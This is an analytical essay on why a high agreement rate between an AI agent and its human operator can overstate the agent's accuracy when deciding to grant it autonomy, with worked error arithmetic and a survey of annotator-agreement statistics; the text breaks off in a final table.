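# When high agreement with a human operator is a misleading reason to grant an AI autonomy

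## How agreement with an operator is used to grant AI autonomy

An AI agent is software, built around one or more AI models, that takes actions as well as producing text. It might issue refunds, book meetings or roll back a faulty software release. Granting an agent autonomy means letting it take some of these actions without a person's involvement, and organisations usually do so in stages. At first the agent only makes suggestions. Then it acts, but only after a person approves each action. Later it handles some kinds of case alone, while people check a sample of its work or step in when something goes wrong.

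Each increase in an agent's autonomy needs a justification, usually a record of agreement with its operator. The operator is the person who used to make these decisions, or who still approves or rejects what the agent proposes. If the agent and the operator reach the same decision in 95 of 100 cases, the agreement rate is 95%, and someone concludes that the agent can manage without the operator. That conclusion may well be correct, but the agent could reach the same rate by being right, by copying the operator, or by making the same mistakes.

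### Levels of autonomy

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, rank agents by the role left to the user. At the lowest of their five levels, the user drives the work and the agent helps on request. At each higher level, the user becomes in turn a collaborator, a consultant whom the agent asks for advice, an approver who clears obstacles and signs off on consequential actions, and finally an observer whose only control is an off-switch. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) brings together several autonomy scales, some of which are based on the range of tasks a system can carry out.

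Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can require a very capable agent to ask before every step, or let a mediocre one run unattended on a simple, narrow task. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agents, describes controls that an organisation can adjust for each task and tool: approval before an action, review after it, and automatic halts at warning signs such as sensitive data or an irreversible step.

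Granting an AI more autonomy is a choice somebody makes about a particular kind of work. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) holds that the trust behind this choice should match the AI's true capability. Nobody can observe that capability directly, so people tend to use the AI's agreement with a human operator instead.

### Promotion rules

The practice is decades old. In *A Learning Interface Agent for Scheduling Meetings*, Kozierok and Maes (1992) built an assistant that stored everything its user did with meeting invitations and predicted the next response from the five most similar past situations. The user could set one confidence threshold above which the agent offered its prediction, and a second, probably higher, above which it acted without asking. Kozierok and Maes defined "better" suggestions as ones that more often matched what the user decided.

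Agreement is attractive because measuring it takes almost no extra work. When an operator already approves or rejects every proposal, the log of those decisions is the evidence. Nobody has to build an answer key, which for many jobs would mean paying experts to work through old cases or waiting months to see how decisions turned out. Some jobs also have no ready-made test. For example, Baqar, Naqvi and Khanda (2025) note in *AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* that no public benchmark exists for agents that make decisions about software releases.

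There is also a decent argument in principle for granting autonomy based on agreement. If an organisation already lets the operator decide alone, an agent that would decide every case the same way would introduce no new mistakes. This holds only if the agent would also match the operator on future cases, including rare ones, and if the operator would have made the same decisions without the agent. Even then, the agent would only be as good as the operator, who can be wrong.

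Baqar and colleagues propose four tiers of autonomy. At first the agent only makes recommendations. After reaching 85% accuracy over 30 recommendations, it can act with approval. After reaching 90% "approval alignment" over 50 actions, it can act alone within fixed limits, for instance by undoing a release that has reached at most 20% of traffic. After a 95% success rate over 100 deployments with no policy violations, it can act freely under continuous audit with a kill switch. Expert review and automated testing are supposed to validate all this, but the criterion still changes from accuracy to approval at exactly the point where the agent stops asking for permission. Fifty actions is also a small sample, since 45 approvals out of 50 is compatible with a long-run approval rate anywhere from about 79% to 96%.

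Elsewhere in the same paper, Baqar and colleagues track how often operators override the agent separately from how often its decisions match what experts conclude afterwards. In their case study, operators overrode 12.6% of actions and experts endorsed 85.2% according to the results table, while the text gives 14.3% and 87.5%. With either pair of figures, the share of actions operators accepted is within about two percentage points of the share experts endorsed. That is mildly encouraging, but Baqar and colleagues describe the figures as "anonymized/simulated", and similar totals do not establish that operators rejected the same actions that experts faulted.

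Other rules blur the distinction between agreement and accuracy. *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, gives agents job titles from Intern to Principal. A Junior agent, which needs approval for every action, becomes eligible for promotion after four weeks in which people accept more than 95% of its recommendations. The framework's table of promotion gates lists the same 95% threshold under accuracy. Other gates cover security testing, business value, incidents and sign-off. A clean incident record is some evidence that an agent's actions were right, because some wrongly approved actions cause visible trouble, but many do not.

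*Six Conditions Determine When AI Earns Autonomy in Any Business Function* (2026), by the market research firm IDC, requires at least 98% concurrence before human review of vendor-risk work ends. Its sample notification to a finance team reports 1,240 invoice exceptions, of which the team modified 15, for a concurrence rate of 98.8%. IDC also requires accuracy thresholds and a period with no high-severity overrides. But reviewers override the agent only when they notice something. A costly error that the team missed would count as concurrence and strengthen the case for giving the agent autonomy.

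The most explicit rule comes from Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, who promote an agent one skill at a time. The agent first observes a professional, then drafts in a sandbox, then produces work that takes effect once the professional approves it, and finally works alone under monitoring. For each window $W$ of consecutive outputs they compute a correction rate, where $c(x)$ is 1 if output $x$ needed a human correction and 0 if it did not:

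$$\rho(W) = \frac{1}{|W|} \sum_{x \in W} c(x)$$

After the sandbox stage, which needs only a period of observation and a person's authorisation, the agent moves up a tier under this condition:

$$\text{Graduate} \iff (C1 \land C2) \land (\neg \text{SCORER} \lor Q1) \land (H_{\text{auth}} = 1)$$

$C1$ holds when the correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier, and $C2$ when it is at or below a fixed ceiling. $Q1$ holds when enough outputs clear a threshold on a separate quality scorer. $H_{\text{auth}}$ holds when a person has explicitly authorised the promotion. The middle bracket applies $Q1$ only where a validated scorer exists. Without one, the rule depends only on the correction rate and the authorisation.

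$C1$ is an odd condition. An agent that never needed a correction would fail it, since its correction rate cannot fall below zero, while an agent whose reviewer was slowly losing interest could pass. Weber and Taneja warn that a low correction rate can mean either competence or a reviewer who has stopped checking carefully. They recommend monitoring the reviewer's engagement and planting occasional test cases, but the formula includes neither safeguard. IDC treats a sustained fall in overrides as the strongest evidence available, more reliable than any single measurement of accuracy. That seems wrong to me without some check on the reviewer, because overrides can fall either when the agent becomes more competent or when the reviewer becomes less attentive.

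International expert guidance from 2026 endorses the general idea of relaxing approval requirements for agents that prove reliable, using performance data to decide when. It does not specify what counts as reliable, so people can easily use agreement with a human operator as the measure. A Utah pilot of AI prescription renewals uses agreement with physicians as a benchmark for reducing review.

Some designs rely on agreement much less. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) would base authorisation on the success rate of the agent's uncorrected outputs, because the quality of corrected work depends on both the agent's competence and the corrector's diligence. *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business AWS, describes a system that measures accuracy against expected outcomes and inserts test cases with known correct behaviour into live traffic. Operators'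 rejections only cap the safety score, so if they reject 30% of proposals, the score cannot exceed 70 out of 100. However, somebody has to write down the expected outcomes, which an organisation can avoid doing if it relies on agreement.

### Three measurements with one name

"Agreement" in these rules can refer to quite different measurements.

Blind agreement means that two parties give the same answer without either having seen the other's. Studies of labelling often come close to this condition. For *AlphaDiana* (2026), a system for measuring how agents perform on reasoning tasks, two people separately labelled the errors in recorded agent runs, and the researchers compared their labels with a language model's. The model agreed with one person 91.5% of the time and with the other 84.5%, an average of 88.0%, while the two people agreed with each other 86.8% of the time. Even a blind agreement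 rate therefore depends on which operator the model is compared with. These raw percentages also include matches that would occur by chance, which a statistic called kappa corrects for.

The approval rate is the share of an agent's proposals that an operator accepts after seeing them. The agent's answer can influence the operator's, and the operator may barely look at the proposal, which is a familiar worry with coding agents that repeatedly ask permission. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) concludes that where approval is a formality, the agent already has more autonomy than the policy grants it. It recommends evidence such as how long approvals take, how often reviewers edit or reject proposals, and whether they catch faulty ones in a test that blocks the action before it does harm. An approval rate is hard to interpret without those figures.

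Replaying old cases shows how often an agent matches an operator's past decisions. Baqar and colleagues suggest replaying at least 100 past incidents to see what the agent would have done. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) draws some of its reference labels from contract reviewers' ordinary working decisions on whether a clause broke the rules. One advantage of old decisions is that the agent could not have influenced them, because it did not yet exist. But if developers trained the agent on the same records, or on similar ones from the same operator, a match may show only that it learned the operator's habits.

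### Three explanations of a high rate

Suppose an office clerk and an AI check the same 100 travel expense claims and agree on 96. In most of those 96, both probably read the receipts and the travel policy properly and reached the correct decision.

But suppose the company stopped paying for airport taxis last year, the clerk missed the memo, and the AI learned the job from the clerk's old decisions. Both wrongly approve five taxi claims, because the AI is imitating the clerk, mistakes included, instead of working out the right answer. Suppose too that three receipts come from Toronto, and both the clerk and the AI read the dollar sign as US dollars. The AI did not learn this mistake from the clerk. The receipts are ambiguous, and each misread them independently. The agreement rate is 96%, but the clerk and the AI agreed on the correct decision for only 88 claims.

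A shared error is any case that both the AI and the clerk get wrong, so the taxi claims are shared errors too. Imitation is treated separately because it has a different remedy. Training the AI on the written policy instead of the clerk's records could fix the taxi errors but would not help with Toronto. Comparing the AI with the clerk on another thousand claims would fix neither problem. Someone has to consult a reference standard, which is the best available account of the right answer that comes from neither the AI nor the clerk. Here that would be the current policy and the card statements.

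Agreement in real comparisons can also hide shared errors. The automated labels in *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark for checking claims made in peer reviews, match a human consensus on 271 of 300 claims, but the paper acknowledges that this does not rule out a bias common to the models and the labelling guidelines. Disagreements are more informative because reviewing them can show which side was wrong. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026), a person and a language model decided which permissions to give an agent, and they differed on 20 of 60 records. A review attributed 10 of those disagreements to human error and 8 to model error, and found 2 ambiguous. Anyone using the person's decisions as the answer key would have marked the model wrong in the 10 cases where the person was mistaken. The sample is small, and a review of disagreements cannot find shared errors, because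 those are among the records on which the two agreed.

### Preferences and facts

All of this assumes that the operator can be wrong, which is not always the case. If a user would rather meet at three than at ten, then three is the right time, and an assistant that predicts "three" is correct. The definition of "better" that Kozierok and Maes adopted was therefore reasonable for a scheduling agent. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) similarly argues that tests of whether AI resembles people should use people's actual responses as the standard for questions that may have no single correct answer, such as whether an act is morally permissible.

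Agreement is far stronger evidence in tasks like these, because the agent is supposed to get the operator's wishes right. Imitating the operator is therefore the agent's job rather than a rival explanation for the agreement. Even approval is less troubling. Kozierok and Maes treated an accepted suggestion as equivalent to a choice the user had made independently, which overstates the agent's foresight, since the user might otherwise have picked another time. But a user who accepts three o'clock is presumably content with it, whereas a wrongly converted receipt is still wrong even if the clerk is content with it.

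Most work involves both matters the user can judge best and matters the user can get wrong. Even scheduling a meeting involves a time zone, which the user can get wrong. The quality rubric in Weber and Taneja scores whether an output has the professional's voice, which the professional is best placed to judge. It also scores whether the output uses approved sources and fabricates nothing, but the professional can fail to notice when it doesn't. The correction rate in their promotion formula combines both kinds of correction, so it could fall almost to zero because the agent had learned the professional's tone, even while the professional kept missing invented details.

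## What an agreement rate implies about accuracy

Suppose an operator approves or refuses refund requests, and company policy gives every request a right answer. The operator gets 10 of every 100 requests wrong. An AI decides the same requests, and neither sees the other's decisions, so any match is blind agreement. To work out how often the AI is wrong, the company needs the agreement rate, the operator's error rate, and the number of requests both get wrong, but it has usually measured only the agreement rate.

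### The arithmetic for yes-or-no decisions

Write $h$ for the operator's error rate, $e$ for the AI's, $d$ for the share of requests on which they disagree, and $s$ for the share that both get wrong. With only two possible answers, two wrong answers must match, so the AI and the operator disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. The operator alone is wrong on a share $h - s$ of requests and the AI alone on $e - s$, which gives

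$$d = (h - s) + (e - s), \quad \text{or} \quad e = d - h + 2s$$

*Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Blum and Mitchell) derives the same relation for any two yes-or-no classifiers. Anyone can count $d$, and an audit of the operator's past work might supply $h$. Finding $s$ is harder because it requires checking decisions on which the AI and the operator agree.

There are limits on what $s$ can be. It can't be negative, and it can't exceed $h$, because every shared error is one of the operator's errors. It also can't fall below $h - d$. An operator's mistake shows up as a disagreement only when the AI gets that case right, so if there are fewer disagreements than operator mistakes, the AI must have repeated the rest. Putting these extremes into the formula gives

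$$|h - d| \le e \le h + d$$

The table applies the formula to four possible AIs, per 100 requests.

| AI | AI's errors | Shared errors | Disagreements | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 0 | 10 | 90% |
| Copy of the operator | 10 | 10 | 0 | 100% |
| 10% error, independent of the operator's | 10 | 1 | 18 | 82% |
| 10% error, on the same hard cases | 10 | 5 | 10 | 90% |

The perfect AI disagrees with the operator on exactly the ten requests that the operator gets wrong, and the copy never disagrees. The AI with independent errors is as accurate as the copy, but it makes most of its mistakes on different requests.

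The last row involves no copying either. Suppose the AI and the operator both get the 80 easy requests right, and each independently gets half of the other 20 wrong. They share five errors because they find the same requests hard. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) builds such difficulty into a statistical model of human labelling, in which an ambiguous item can lead two annotators to the same mistake. This AI is wrong on 10% of requests and the perfect AI on none, yet both agree with the operator 90% of the time.

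If the company requires 95% agreement, only the copy passes. Any AI that agrees with this operator on exactly 95% of requests has an error rate of $2s - 0.05$, where $s$ is the fraction of requests that both get wrong. Since $s$ must lie between 0.05 and 0.10, the AI is wrong on 5% to 15% of requests and shares at least half of the operator's errors. An AI that was wrong on only 2% of requests could agree with this operator at most 92% of the time, so it would miss the threshold.

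A 95% agreement rate means 95% accuracy only when the AI shares exactly half of the operator's errors. This follows from the same formula, by which the AI's accuracy minus the agreement rate equals $h - 2s$, a relation that also appears in *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021). The two figures can match by luck. In a four-item example from that paper, two models agree on two items and the first model is right on two, so agreement and accuracy are both 50%, even though both models are wrong on one of the items where they agree.

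When the AI shares fewer than half of the operator's errors, agreement understates its accuracy. The independent AI in the table would seem to be wrong 18% of the time, though its actual error rate is 10%. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, point out that computer diagnosis looks worse than it is when researchers take the physician's diagnosis as correct. Walter and Irwig similarly point out that assuming a senior clinician never errs, at least relative to junior students, biases the estimated error rates of everybody else. When the AI shares more than half of the operator's errors, agreement overstates its accuracy. This is always the case for an AI that agrees with the refund operator on more than 95% of requests.

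### More than two options

Suppose the operator can also send a request for investigation. Now both parties can be wrong and still disagree. If $u$ is the share of requests on which they give different wrong answers, and $s$ now counts only matching wrong answers, the formula becomes

$$e = d - h + 2s + u$$

The bounds stay the same. The AI can be wrong only where it disagrees with the operator or repeats one of the operator's mistakes, so its error rate still cannot exceed $h + d$. But a disagreement no longer guarantees that one of them is right, so a reviewer who finds that the operator was wrong can't assume that the AI was correct.

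Extra options also make agreement better evidence if two judges err independently, because they will seldom pick the same wrong answer from many. A match should then usually mean that both are right. But wrong answers tend to cluster. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) reports that when two AI models were both wrong about an image, they chose the same wrong option 64–74% of the time, compared with 26–27% after the researchers shuffled the pairing of items.

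### The case for relying on agreement

The upper bound is a good argument for promoting an AI based on its agreement rate. It implies that $e - h \le d$, so an AI that agrees with the operator on 95% of requests makes at most five more errors per hundred than the operator does. The company can rely on this without knowing the operator's error rate, how the AI learned the job, or whether its errors are independent. A company that has been content with an operator for years has in effect accepted $h$, and high blind agreement limits how far the AI's error rate can exceed it.

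The US Food and Drug Administration accepts a version of this argument for medical tests. Its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) covers new tests for conditions with no reference standard. If nobody can construct one, the agency recommends that the maker show that the new test agrees sufficiently with an existing method. But it does not let the maker present this agreement as accuracy, and it warns that "Two tests could agree and both be wrong."

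The argument from agreement to accuracy is strongest when the operator is very accurate. The range of possible error rates for the AI is twice as wide as the smaller of the operator's error rate $h$ and the disagreement rate $d$. If the operator errs on only 1% of requests, an AI with 95% agreement must be wrong on between 4% and 6%. For most purposes, the agreement rate can then replace a direct measurement of accuracy.

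A company can learn more by having a reviewer work out the right answer whenever the AI and the operator disagree. Errors they share add equally to both error rates, so they don't affect the difference between the two. Suppose the AI and the operator disagree on five requests in a hundred, and a reviewer who checks the policy finds the AI right on four and the operator right on one. The AI then makes three fewer errors per hundred than the operator, however many of the other 95 they both got wrong. If the operator's error rate is 10%, the AI's is 7%.

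So it is reasonable to rely on agreement when the operator is good, the comparison is blind, and the test cases resemble future ones and are numerous enough to estimate $d$ properly. But the bound also limits how much better than the operator the AI can be. An AI that agrees with the operator 95% of the time can make at most five fewer errors per hundred cases. A company that grants autonomy only to AIs above this threshold therefore rejects bad ones, but also any that are much better than its staff.

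### Severity and scale

An error rate counts every mistake equally. Suppose five of the 100 refund requests are fraudulent. The operator refuses all five, but also wrongly refuses ten honest customers. The AI makes the same decisions, except that it pays all five fraudulent requests. It agrees with the operator on 95% of requests and is wrong on 15%, five percentage points more than the operator, as the bound allows. But it catches no fraud. An honest customer can complain and get the money later, whereas the company may never recover what it pays to a fraudster.

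The FDA recommends reporting agreement on positive and negative results separately. Doing so here would show that the AI approved all 85 requests that the operator approved, but refused only ten of the 15 (67%) that the operator refused. The direction of the comparison also matters. The operator refused all ten requests that the AI refused, so someone who started from the AI's refusals would report 100% agreement and miss the five requests that the operator refused and the AI approved.

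A company could instead assign a penalty to each kind of error. Shared errors would still cancel in a comparison, since both parties would receive the same penalty. But they do not cancel in some popular scores, such as F1, which combines the share of actual positives that a system finds with the share of its positive answers that are correct. *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026) shows that the cases on which two systems agree can determine which one scores higher.

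In their example, two classifiers disagree on three of ten items. The first answers yes to all three and the second answers no, and the correct answer is yes for only one of them. Both classifiers answer yes to three of the other items and no to the remaining four. The second classifier is more accurate whatever the correct answers to those seven are, but which classifier has the higher F1 depends on them. Suppose the correct answer is yes for three of the seven. If both classifiers answered no to those three, the first has the higher F1 (0.2 versus 0). If both answered yes to them, the second does (0.86 versus 0.8).

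The number of decisions matters as well. At a 10% error rate, an operator who handles 100 requests a day makes ten mistakes. An AI that handles 10,000 requests a day with a 15% error rate makes 1,500, or 500 more than operators with a 10% error rate would make on the same requests. Even if the AI's error rate were the same as the operator's, its mistakes could do more damage. Operators on a team make different mistakes, so a customer whom one wrongly refuses may be approved by another. If the company replaces the whole team with an AI that copies one operator perfectly, the AI's agreement rate with that operator is 100%, but the operator's blind spots now apply to every customer, and a fraudster who discovers one can exploit it until somebody notices.

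### Why two judges cannot reveal their own accuracy

If nobody has measured the operator's error rate, a 95% agreement rate rules out very little. The AI and the operator could each be wrong on 2.5% of requests, never on the same one, or each could be wrong on half of all requests, mostly the same ones. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) similarly concludes that in audits of AI outputs, one human label per output is generally not enough to determine the AI's accuracy if the auditors' reliability is unknown.

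Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) points out in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* that two experts who disagree can't both be perfect, but complete agreement doesn't rule out any combination of scores. Disagreement can therefore reveal errors even without an answer key. If two experts agree on 95% of requests, at least one of them must be wrong on at least 2.5%. Corrada-Emmanuel applies a more elaborate version of this reasoning to 25 comparisons of chatbot answers. Two judges, a panel of researchers and GPT-4, had marked each comparison as a win for one side or a tie. Using only the totals, he shows that no answer key would make both judges more than 46% accurate on all three verdicts. This method can't detect errors that the judges share.

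Even if two judges' errors are independent, their answers alone are not enough to work out how accurate each judge is. Two judges who answer yes or no can produce four combinations of answers. The shares of these combinations add up to one, so any three of them determine the fourth. That leaves three known numbers and five unknowns: the share of requests that deserve a refund, and each judge's error rates on requests that deserve a refund and on those that don't.

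Hui and Walter found a way around this for two judges who work on two populations. If the condition is more common in one population than in the other, and each judge's error rates are the same in both, the results give six independent numbers from which to estimate six unknowns. They tried this on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using results from a US school district, where the disease was rare, and a Missouri sanatorium, where it was common. Without records of who was ill, they estimated that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. The sanatorium study also reported on 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture, and the tests missed 3.0% and 3.3% of them.

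That result is impressive, particularly since the method assumes that the two tests err independently given the patient's true condition, even though both look for a skin reaction. But the comparison covers only missed cases, not false alarms. A company could try the same method on refund requests from new and long-standing customers, if fraud is more common among new ones. But if the AI had copied the operator, their decisions would match perfectly in both groups, and the method would estimate both error rates as zero.

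### Three or more judges

With a third judge, one population can be enough. Assume that all three judges err independently, that each is right more than half the time, and that each judge's errors are equally likely in both directions, so that it wrongly approves a bad request as often as it wrongly refuses a good one. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the accuracies of the first two judges, their agreement rate is

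$$a_{12} = p_1 p_2 + (1 - p_1)(1 - p_2)$$

because they agree when both are right or both are wrong. This rearranges to $2a_{12} - 1 = (2p_1 - 1)(2p_2 - 1)$. The other two pairs give matching equations, and combining all three yields

$$2p_1 - 1 = \sqrt{\frac{(2a_{12} - 1)(2a_{13} - 1)}{2a_{23} - 1}}$$

Suppose the operator and the AI agree on 82% of requests, and a third judge agrees with each of them on 74%. These rates are enough to calculate all three accuracies without knowing any of the right answers. For the operator, the right-hand side is $\sqrt{0.64 \times 0.48 / 0.48} = 0.8$, which means an accuracy of 0.9. The AI's accuracy is also 0.9. For the third judge, the right-hand side is $\sqrt{0.48 \times 0.48 / 0.64} = 0.6$, which means an accuracy of 0.8.

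The formula has to assume that the judges are better than chance, because three judges with accuracies of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 would produce the same agreement rates as judges with accuracies of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8. The assumption about the direction of errors can make the estimate too high. Suppose half of all requests are fraudulent, and three judges each miss 30% of the frauds but never refuse an honest customer. Each judge is 85% accurate. Even if they miss frauds independently of one another, the formula puts their accuracy at 88%, because all their errors fall on the same half of the requests. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) accepts the general equations that relate agreement to error, but calls their application to independent classifiers flawed.

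*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a more flexible method, developed for errors in patient records. It allows more than two answers and lets each judge's error rates depend on the true answer. The calculation starts with a guess at the right answer to every case, for example from a majority vote. It estimates each judge's error rates against those guesses, then revises the guesses by giving more weight to the judges who seem reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. But like the simpler formula, the method assumes that the judges err independently once the true answer is fixed.

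An AI that copies the operator violates that assumption completely. In the example with three judges, suppose the AI agrees with the operator on 100% of requests because it is a copy, while the third judge still agrees with each of them on 74%. The formula now gives $\sqrt{1 \times 0.48 / 0.48} = 1$ for both the operator and the AI, which corresponds to 100% accuracy, although both are wrong 10% of the time. The third judge's estimated accuracy drops from 80% to 74%, since the formula counts every disagreement with the pair as that judge's mistake. With three equations and three unknowns, the estimates fit the agreement rates exactly, so the error can't be detected from those rates. Weaker dependence causes a smaller error of the same kind. Three judges who are each 90% accurate but struggle with the same 20 hard requests, as in the last row of the table, would have an estimated accuracy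 of about 95%.

Platanios and colleagues studied a system that learns from web text whether a phrase names, say, a river or a fruit. Its designers had tried to make its classifiers err independently, but the classifiers' errors were still dependent. When the researchers assumed independence among three of the classifiers, the estimated error rates were off by 2.8 percentage points on average, and some were impossible. The estimates were off by only 0.5 points on average when the researchers used four classifiers and looked for the error rates that fit the observed agreement with as little dependence as possible. On brain-imaging data, the same method was off by an average of 11 points with four classifiers and 4.4 with eight.

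These are good results for a method that uses no answer key. But the looser rule would still fail if the AI copied the operator. Two perfect judges have no errors to share, so "both perfect" is always the explanation with the least dependence.

### Recent work on evaluation without an answer key

Interest in these methods has revived because developers now use language models to judge the work of other language models, often in panels. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences relate, and took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer. If $n$ judges have an average correlation $\rho$ between their errors, a standard formula gives the number of independent judges they are worth:

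$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n - 1)\rho}$$

An operator and a perfect copy make the same errors ($\rho = 1$), so together they count as only one independent judge. Kohli's nine models counted as 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of similar accuracy would almost never all be wrong together. Combining the models' votes with Dawid and Skene's method or weighted voting closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

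Better models do not necessarily provide more independent evidence. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) created ten judges by prompting five small open models in two ways each, and found that the ten carried about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies were far more accurate, at 91–93%, but their errors were so strongly correlated that they counted as only 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was still the most accurate of any panel on that test. Such a panel is useful because its members are individually accurate, and their agreement adds little evidence.

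Some researchers try to model the dependence between judges instead of assuming they are independent. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, prove that methods which assume independence can have a constant error rate however many judges there are, even when each judge is better than chance, because they count a shared swing towards the wrong answer as overwhelming evidence. Their model allows for such swings and did better than the classical methods on three real datasets. *CARE* (2026) models the judges' scores as a mixture of true quality and hidden influences that affect all of them, and reports up to 26.8% less error than existing methods of combining scores.

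Another approach is peer prediction, which scores an answer by how well it helps predict other participants' answers. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) found that these scores rose with model size across 85 subject areas and correlated with accuracy.

All this makes agreement data more useful, but it cannot guarantee that the judges agree because they are right. *Who can we trust?* (2026), which estimates the reliability of AI judges without labels, acknowledges that better agreement does not mean shared biases are gone. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (2026) makes the related point that, without further assumptions, a leaderboard's scores reveal neither the tests' error rates nor how correlated their errors are.

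On the receipts from Toronto, a clerk and an AI both took Canadian dollars for US dollars. If a hundred AIs read scans of those receipts that show only a dollar sign, they will return the same answers whether the money was Canadian or American, though those answers are right in only one case. Chang and Zhang (2026) prove more generally, in *Multi-Agent Screening*, that whenever the judges' answers depend on the truth only through something they all see, no statistic of those answers can distinguish a correct consensus from a mistaken one. A method like Dawid and Skene's may find a hidden split that explains the votes very well, but treating that split as the truth is a further assumption that cannot be tested using the votes. Models of shared influences, such as *CARE*, likewise require some outside reason for deciding which hidden factor is quality.

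Rules that promote an AI based on approval can also overlook good cases that the AI rejected, because the operator may see only the cases it passes on. Chang and Zhang imagine a conference where three AI reviewers nominate 200 of 1,000 papers and human experts accept 120 of those. The acceptance rate is 60%, but none or all of the other 800 papers could be acceptable, so the AI reviewers may have found anywhere from 13% to 100% of the acceptable papers.

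Comparing which accepted papers each reviewer nominated helps narrow down how many good papers they missed. If a good paper that appeals to one reviewer is at least as likely as any other good paper to appeal to the rest, the small overlap between their nominations implies that they missed at least 150 good papers and found at most 44% of them all. Without that assumption, somebody has to read rejected papers. A random sample of 192 would be enough to estimate the number of good papers missed to within 50, with 95% confidence. The sample would not need to be larger if the conference had a hundred AI reviewers instead of three.

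## What studies of agreement between annotators show

### Reliability and validity

Researchers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. They often pay annotators to label data, such as by marking comments as toxic or scans as showing a tumour, without having the right labels to check against. So several annotators label the same items separately, and researchers measure how often the labels match.

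Agreement between annotators measures reliability, which is how consistently different judges, or one judge at different times, give the same answer. Validity is how well a measure captures what it should, which here is the correct decision. If a question has one right answer, judges who keep disagreeing cannot all be right, so poor reliability suggests poor validity. But good reliability does not establish validity. The clerk and the AI who both read Canadian dollars as US dollars are perfectly reliable on those receipts, and they would probably give the same wrong amounts again next week.

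The statistical model of labelling by Chew and colleagues makes the gap explicit. Treating labels as numbers, they write the label that annotator $i$ gives item $j$ on occasion $t$ as

$$Y_{ijt} = \mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$$

Here $\mu_j$ is the true label, $\beta_j$ is error that comes from the item, $\rho_i$ is the annotator's habitual error, and $\sigma_{ijt}$ is a temporary lapse, for example from tiredness. Lapses make annotators disagree with their colleagues and with their own earlier answers, while habitual errors make them disagree with colleagues who don't share the habit. But $\beta_j$ is the same for everyone who sees the item, so comparing annotators can't separate it from the true label.

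In one illustration, two annotators each twice judge the false claim that coffee cures depression, and both call it unverifiable each time. They agree perfectly with each other and with their own earlier labels, but all four labels are wrong.

Agreement coefficients, the standard scores for comparing annotators' judgments, don't test whether those judgments are correct. In *Beyond correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) cite three conditions that the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff set for reading a coefficient as a measure of reliability: the judges must work independently from the same instructions, they must be interchangeable, and the correct answers must be unknown. Comparisons between an AI and its operator often break these conditions. In an approval rate, the two judgments aren't independent, because the operator has seen the AI's proposal. Anyone who uses the operator's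 decisions as the answer key is no longer treating the operator and the AI as interchangeable.

Elangovan and colleagues add that these coefficients suit the random errors people make, which vary between attempts. Machines tend to make systematic errors, which recur every time, and a coefficient can't reveal those if the other judge makes them too.

### Correcting for chance

The simplest measure is percent agreement, which is the same as the agreement rate. Its weakness is that two judges who approve nearly everything will usually agree, whether or not they have looked at the cases.

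Suppose an AI and an operator decide the same 1,000 refund requests, and each approves 970. They both approve 945 and both reject 5. They disagree on the other 50, so their agreement is 95%.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, subtracts the agreement that two judges would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the two judges' decisions were unrelated. Two unrelated judges who each approve 97% of requests would both approve $0.97^2$ of them and both reject $0.03^2$, so $p_e = 0.9418$. That gives

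$$\kappa = \frac{0.95 - 0.9418}{1 - 0.9418} \approx 0.14$$

on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The AI and the operator agree only slightly more often than two people rolling dice with the same approval rate.

Krippendorff's alpha equals $1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. It can handle more than two judges, missing labels and ordered scales, where it counts a 1 and a 2 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 and a 4. For two judges who approve equally often, alpha is almost identical to kappa, and here it is also 0.14.

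The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed AC1, which uses the same formula as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. Gwet reasoned that judges agree by luck only on cases where they are guessing. For two possible answers, he set chance agreement at $p_e = 2\pi(1 - \pi)$, where $\pi$ is the average share of approvals. In the example, $p_e$ is only 0.058, and AC1 is 0.95.

The table compares this AI with two others. One approves every request, and the other works on a batch in which it and the operator each approve exactly half.

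| AI | Agreement rate | Cohen's kappa | Krippendorff's alpha | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves 970 of 1,000, as the operator does | 95% | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.95 |
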